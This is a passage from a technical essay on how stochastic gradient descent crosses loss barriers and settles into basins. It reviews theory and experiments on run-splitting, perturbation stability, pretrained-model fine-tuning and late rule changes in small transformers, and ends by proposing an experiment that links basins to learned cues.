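Large-deviation theory, the study of the probabilities of rare events, avoids some of these approximations. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) apply it directly to the discrete steps of SGD with a small constant learning rate, rather than to a continuous approximation.

They start by assigning a cost to every possible path γ through parameter space. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, the cost is

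∫ ‖γ′(t) + ∇L(γ(t))‖² / (2σ²) dt.

SGD follows a path with probability roughly exp(−S/η), where S is the path's action. The action is zero for a path that follows the negative gradient and positive for one that climbs. The smallest action for a climb from a minimum to a neighbouring saddle is 2ΔL/σ². For the one-unit model this gives a waiting time of order exp(1/(2ησ²)), the same exponential factor as in the Eyring-Kramers formula.

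They then draw a graph in which each connected set of minima, saddles or maxima is a node, and each link is assigned the lowest cost of any path between the nodes it joins. A node's energy E is the lowest total cost of a set of links that leads to it from every other node. The long-run probability of being near that node is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η). The theorem allows whole curves or surfaces of solutions, provided there are finitely many connected sets.

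With constant Gaussian noise, the energy is 2L/σ² plus a constant. Solutions with equal loss therefore have equal energy, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them SGD favours. It gives probabilities only up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially in 1/η, so it leaves out the flatness weights in the Gibbs distribution.

Noise that depends on position can give equally good solutions different energies. Azizian and colleagues examine a minimum near which the noise is at most proportional to the loss times the Hessian. The flatter this minimum is, the higher the lower bound on the energy of every other set of critical points. The bound depends only logarithmically on the minimum's depth. SGD can therefore be more likely to be at a sufficiently flat minimum than anywhere else, even when a deeper minimum exists.

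The theorem requires random variation in every direction at every point, which excludes solutions where the noise vanishes. It also excludes the one-unit model, where the noise in the direction of b is zero at b = 0. Minibatch noise from n fixed examples spans at most n − 1 directions. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, that is fewer than 50,000 of the 14.7 million directions in parameter space. An overparameterized network trained with ordinary minibatch noise therefore fails this condition at every point, unless another source adds noise in the remaining directions.

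Azizian and colleagues cite work by Wojtowytsch on a continuous approximation of SGD, in which the long-run distribution concentrates on a manifold of global minimizers when the noise vanishes there.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, use the same approach to estimate how long SGD takes to first reach a global minimum. The mean number of steps is roughly exp(E/η), where E now depends on the barriers and the starting point. If every local minimum is a global minimum, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η. This result does not distinguish between cues, because reaching either a shape solution or a background solution counts as reaching a global minimum.

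They also tested the theory on a function of two parameters with three minima. For each learning rate η, they ran SGD with artificial Gaussian noise 500 times, starting near the middle minimum and stopping at the global minimum. The mean number of steps grew exponentially with 1/η, as predicted. Some runs went directly to the global minimum, but others first fell into the minimum on the far side and had to climb out. These detours dominated the mean, so the deepest trap within reach determined the average time. Similarly, a third group of solutions could delay a change of cue even when the barrier between the two cues is low.

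The results differ most in what they assume about noise and about the minima:

| Result | Noise | Must minima be isolated? | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyring-Kramers formula | Constant, equal in all directions | Yes, with no zero curvatures | Escape time exponential in barrier height divided by T |
| Shi and colleagues | Constant, equal in all directions | Not for the Gibbs distribution to exist | Rate of approach to the Gibbs distribution |
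| Xie and colleagues | Proportional to the Hessian | In effect, since the theory ignores flat directions | Escape time exponential in B/η and in flatness |
| Mori and colleagues | Proportional to the Hessian and the loss | In effect, since flat directions are frozen | Escape time a power of the loss ratio, infinite at zero loss |
| Azizian and colleagues | Some variation in every direction, everywhere | No, but finitely many connected sets | Long-run probabilities and arrival times, exponential in 1/η |

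### Whether networks cross barriers in practice

Xie and colleagues believe that crossing matters a great deal. In their account, SGD moves from one valley to another during training and spends more time in the flatter ones. Large batches weaken the noise and make the wait before each crossing exponentially longer, so training ends before the network has visited enough flat minima. If the exponent in their formula is 3 for a batch of 32, it is 24 for a batch of 256 at the same learning rate, and the exponential factor rises from about 20 to more than 20 billion. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size would cancel this increase.

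They measured escapes from valleys in small fully connected networks trained on four tabular datasets, repeating each setting 100 times. The escape rate depended exponentially on batch size and learning rate, as the formula predicts, and the theory fitted escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps. Small networks can therefore leave a valley within a realistic training run.

The experiment is weaker evidence that noise favours some valleys over others. Xie and colleagues varied sharpness by rescaling all the parameters, which shrinks the whole landscape and makes every valley steeper by the same factor. They therefore compared a valley with a narrower copy of itself, not with a flatter neighbour. Each run ended once the parameters left the valley, so the results don't show which solution came next or whether it computed a different function.

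Mori and colleagues measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold instead of observing a crossing directly, because it is hard to tell when a network crosses a saddle. Their formula matched the results for linear regression, which has only one minimum, and for a network with ten hidden units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. For the network, they chose n = 9 to obtain the fit, although the Hessian suggested a value of about ten.

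The same theories also provide the case against crossing. As the loss falls, minibatch noise fades and the time needed to cross a barrier grows without limit. Most training schedules also lower the learning rate. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the learning rate for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.006 to 0.0005. Under constant-noise theory, this multiplies the exponent in the crossing time by 12. If the exponential factor were e⁵ (about 150) at the start, it would be e⁶⁰ (about 10²⁶) at the end.

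The two positions are compatible if crossings happen mainly while the learning rate is high and the loss is well above zero. Evidence that small batches or large steps lead to flatter minima can't establish whether crossings happen, because drift lowers sharpness without a crossing, and large steps can make a sharp minimum unstable even without noise. A flatter basin also doesn't necessarily mean a different cue, since every solution of the one-unit model is equally sharp. While the loss is high, the ordinary gradient also changes which cues the network uses, so a change of cue at that stage need not involve a crossing.

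## Copies split off during training: when the basin is settled

Noise may move networks between basins mainly early in training. Splitting a run into copies can show when it stops doing so.

### Splitting a run

Frankle and colleagues introduced this test. They train a network for k steps, make two copies and train each to the end with its own data order and image augmentation. They then use 30 points to estimate the error barrier along the straight line between the finished networks, and call the network stable at step k if the barrier is below 2 percentage points. The table gives the earliest stable k for each network, based on test error. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

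| Network | Training data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Splitting the runs at initialization raised the error between the copies to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. From the steps in the table onward, data order no longer affected which linear basin a network ended up in.

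When the two ImageNet networks became stable depends on which error one measures. By training error, ResNet-50 became stable after epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested. Training error is more relevant to the zero-loss set, so large networks may settle later than the table suggests.

A late split also gives the copies less time to move apart, which could by itself make them look stable. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after every split, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were the same, so stability depends on the state the network has reached by step k.

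Comparing two copies tests only the line between them. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) split runs into many copies and examined the region between all of them. Beyond a certain point in training, the centre of this region performed better than the copies at its corners. The copies differed from one another in as many independent directions as their number allowed, even with 300 copies of LeNet. A linear basin is therefore large, and the networks inside it need not all compute the same function.

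### One changed weight

In these experiments the copies receive different noise at every step after the split, so it is unclear which part of the noise separated them. To remove this ambiguity, Kwok and colleagues trained a network to step t, copied it and changed the weights of one copy once. Both copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the two copies stayed identical to the end of training, so any barrier between them must come from that single perturbation.

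The size of each perturbation was measured relative to the network's random initial weights. Its direction was either random or that of the gradient on one minibatch, which imitates an extra training step. The main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose during the first 2 percent of training and then fell steadily.

At initialization, a minibatch perturbation of 0.01 percent was enough to produce a large barrier in training loss, and so was a similarly small change to a single weight. The single-weight change is smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so two runs with the same random seed could end in different basins.

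The sensitivity faded quickly. By step 125, 0.5 percent of the way through training, the same perturbations led to much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10 percent still produced a barrier.

The one-unit model with two cues shows why a network might become harder to divert. In the run from (0.10, 0.09), a perturbation of length 0.007 at the start is enough to change which weight is larger, and so which cue the model learns. By time 1.6 the shortest perturbation that does this has length 0.17, and by time 3 it has length 0.69, nearly a hundred times as long as at the start. In this model a change of basin can also change the cue, but the ResNet experiment didn't test cues.

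Kwok and colleagues also tried to remove the barriers by matching the hidden units of the two copies. The matching did not reduce the barriers at all, although the copies had started with their units in the same order. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar internal representations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, but acknowledge that a better matching method might still remove the barriers.

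Extending the warm-up, the initial period of rising learning rate, from 2 to 20 percent of training made the network more stable. Of the single changes tested, switching from a 20-layer network to a wider 8-layer one improved stability the most, but this changed both width and depth, so their effects can't be separated. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped further, though barriers still appeared after perturbations at initialization. The paper's main text and appendix report opposite effects for batch size and weight decay, so those results are unclear.

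### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on the other. The table shows the results of perturbing one copy at the first of 20,000 fine-tuning steps. Distance is the length of the difference between the copies' final parameters.

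| Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Size of perturbation | Barrier in training loss | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.001% | 0.00 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.00 | 40.4 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 0.001% | 0.00 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.01 | 70.7 |

The copies moved far apart even after the smallest perturbation, and a perturbation a thousand times larger hardly changed the final distance between them. Small differences still grow during fine-tuning, but here the copies stayed within one linear basin.

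More pretraining did not always increase stability. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five fine-tuning tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. One was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They found the same tendency when fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on mathematical word problems.

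The last BERT checkpoint was a less stable starting point than the first, but it led to higher accuracy after fine-tuning on QNLI, 91 percent compared with 84 percent. This counts against one possible explanation for the instability, that long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle.

### Copies can drift together

ResNet-20 becomes stable after about five passes through its training images, almost certainly before it fits them. The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora therefore applies only after such a network has settled into a linear basin, so it cannot explain which basin the network settles into.

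The cue could still change after the basin is settled. A splitting experiment compares the copies with each other, not with the network they came from. In the limit of a small learning rate, drift from label noise is deterministic, so two copies of a fitted network follow the same path. Suppose we split the model on the two-cue ellipse when it relies 93 percent on cue 2. After about 37,000 steps with label noise, both copies rely only 10 percent on cue 2. There is almost no barrier between them, so the model counts as stable under this test even though both copies have changed cue. To detect the change, we would have to compare a copy with its starting point. The loss on the straight line between them reaches about 0.025.

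Drift could also carry a network out of its linear basin along a curved path. Frankle and colleagues expect such paths, with constant error, to connect all the networks they examined. However, Di Carlo and colleagues found bumps in curvature between copies, and similar bumps could oppose the drift.

### The same cue in different basins

Networks in separate basins can still learn the same cue. In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, networks from ten random starts all preferred colour, although networks that start from different random weights usually have barriers between them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) suggests that runs that end in different places can also be equally good. It found pairs of CIFAR-10 runs whose test accuracy differed by more than 1 percentage point, but after long training, a run's advantage on one test set had almost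 no correlation with its performance on new images. The study did not measure barriers or cues.

Data order sometimes affects how a network generalizes. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two objects are the same. All runs of a given model started from identical weights and differed only in how the training examples were batched. In each of the two configurations that generalized best, the five runs formed two groups, with one run of one model and two runs of the other doing much worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar test sets. The experiment effectively split copies at the first step of fine-tuning and then tested their behaviour, but five runs are few and nobody measured the loss barriers between them.

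*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* found that data order during fine-tuning usually mattered much less. It pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric relations between cities and fine-tuned them on a new task. The fine-tuning data used cities within one of two regions, and the test mixed the regions. Test accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent across the pretraining runs. When seven of the pretrained models were each fine-tuned with 14 different data orders, accuracy varied much only for those with borderline scores.

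The same study also examined what makes a pretraining run successful. It combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. A successful run's advantage therefore came from the combination of initial weights and data order, and it must have developed during pretraining.

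The two fine-tuning results are compatible if data order matters mainly when the starting point is close to a boundary between outcomes. In the one-unit model, for example, a small perturbation changes which cue the model learns only when the two weights are nearly equal. But neither study measured how close its starting points were to such a boundary.

### Rules that change after the loss has levelled off

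A network's behaviour on conflicting inputs can still change after the loss has levelled off, so its cue is not always settled early. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found a clear example in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, where they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. In the training questions, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front always gives the right answer. The two rules differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule, which is correct, moves the main auxiliary, "does", while the linear rule moves the first one, "doesn't".

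By the time the training loss levelled off, every run was using the linear rule, and accuracy on the conflicting sentences was zero. The runs then began to get some of these sentences right. In many runs, accuracy on them swung widely, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable. Across different mixtures of training data, the runs whose behaviour stabilized ended with accuracy on the conflicting sentences near 0 or 100 percent, which means they were following one rule.

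This looks more like drift between cues than any of the image experiments does. The models learn to predict every word, and several words can follow the same beginning, so no model can bring the loss to zero and the noise also persists. Blanc and colleagues hoped to extend their label-noise theorem to this kind of data.

Other features of the result fit drift less well. Label-noise drift lowers sharpness steadily, and it is hard to see why it would make accuracy swing back and forth. The models were also trained with Adam, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. A loss curve that looks flat may still be falling slightly, in which case the ordinary gradient could be responsible. Qin and colleagues varied both the initial weights and the data order between runs and did not measure barriers, so we can't use their data to tell these explanations apart.

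A second study found temporary rules in a simpler setting. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data by counting the two kinds of parenthesis or by checking that they nest properly. Some one-layer models trained without weight decay temporarily used only the first symbol to classify strings on which the two rules disagree. At those checkpoints, they already classified at least 99 percent of the familiar strings correctly. The study used five sets of initial weights and three data orders for each configuration, but it did not split runs partway through training.

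The timing can also differ between runs of the same network. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a coloured pixel that revealed the label. In many runs, accuracy on images with and without the pixel rose together for hundreds of steps before a lasting gap opened between them. The number of training steps did not predict when the gap would open. A simple classifier that used the recent history of the loss, confidence, weights and gradients predicted whether it would open within the next 200 steps with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Monin excluded runs in which the gap opened very early, so the experiment doesn't show how common late changes are.

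### An experiment that would connect basins to cues

The splitting experiments measure barriers without testing cues, and the studies of rules test behaviour without measuring barriers. A single experiment could do both.

The question-formation task would be a good place to start, because both rules fit the training questions and the models are known to change rule late in training. The setup in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) would take less compute. It trains one- and two-layer transformers on tasks with a shortcut and a true rule, tests both every 100 epochs, and saves a checkpoint whenever accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut changes by 10 percentage points. Every training example would have to agree with both rules, because otherwise the loss itself would favour the true one.

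The experiment would begin with several runs from different initial weights. Researchers would save checkpoints of each run before it fits the data, when it first fits the data, and long afterwards. Monin's results suggest choosing these points by each run's loss and behaviour instead of by a fixed step number. At each checkpoint, the researchers would make ten copies and train them with different data orders. If each copy were equally likely to learn either cue, independently of the others, all ten would agree only about once in 500 times. Agreement would therefore be good evidence that the cue was already settled at the checkpoint or that the copies were moving together.

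During training, researchers would record each copy's loss on the full training set, the trace of its Hessian, and its answers on inputs where the cues conflict. At the end, they would measure the loss barriers along straight lines between the copies, and between each copy and the checkpoint it came from. For pairs that use different cues, they would also match the hidden units and search for a curved low-loss path. The Hessian trace along that path would show whether drift could carry a model from one cue to the other.

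Repeating the runs with half the learning rate would help identify what causes any change of cue. This comparison requires plain SGD with a constant learning rate and label noise of fixed strength, because the predictions below do not hold for Adam.

| Cause of the change | Training loss during the change | Effect of halving the learning rate | Behaviour of copies from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
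| Ordinary gradient | Falls | About twice as many steps | Change together, unless noise separates them early |
| Label-noise drift | Stays low | About four times as many steps | Change together |
| Barrier crossing | Rises, then falls | Exponentially more steps | Change at random times |

For barrier crossing, the increase can be very large, such as roughly 300-fold in the one-unit model with constant noise. The researchers would therefore have to train the slower copies for at least four times as many steps before concluding that drift had not changed their cue.
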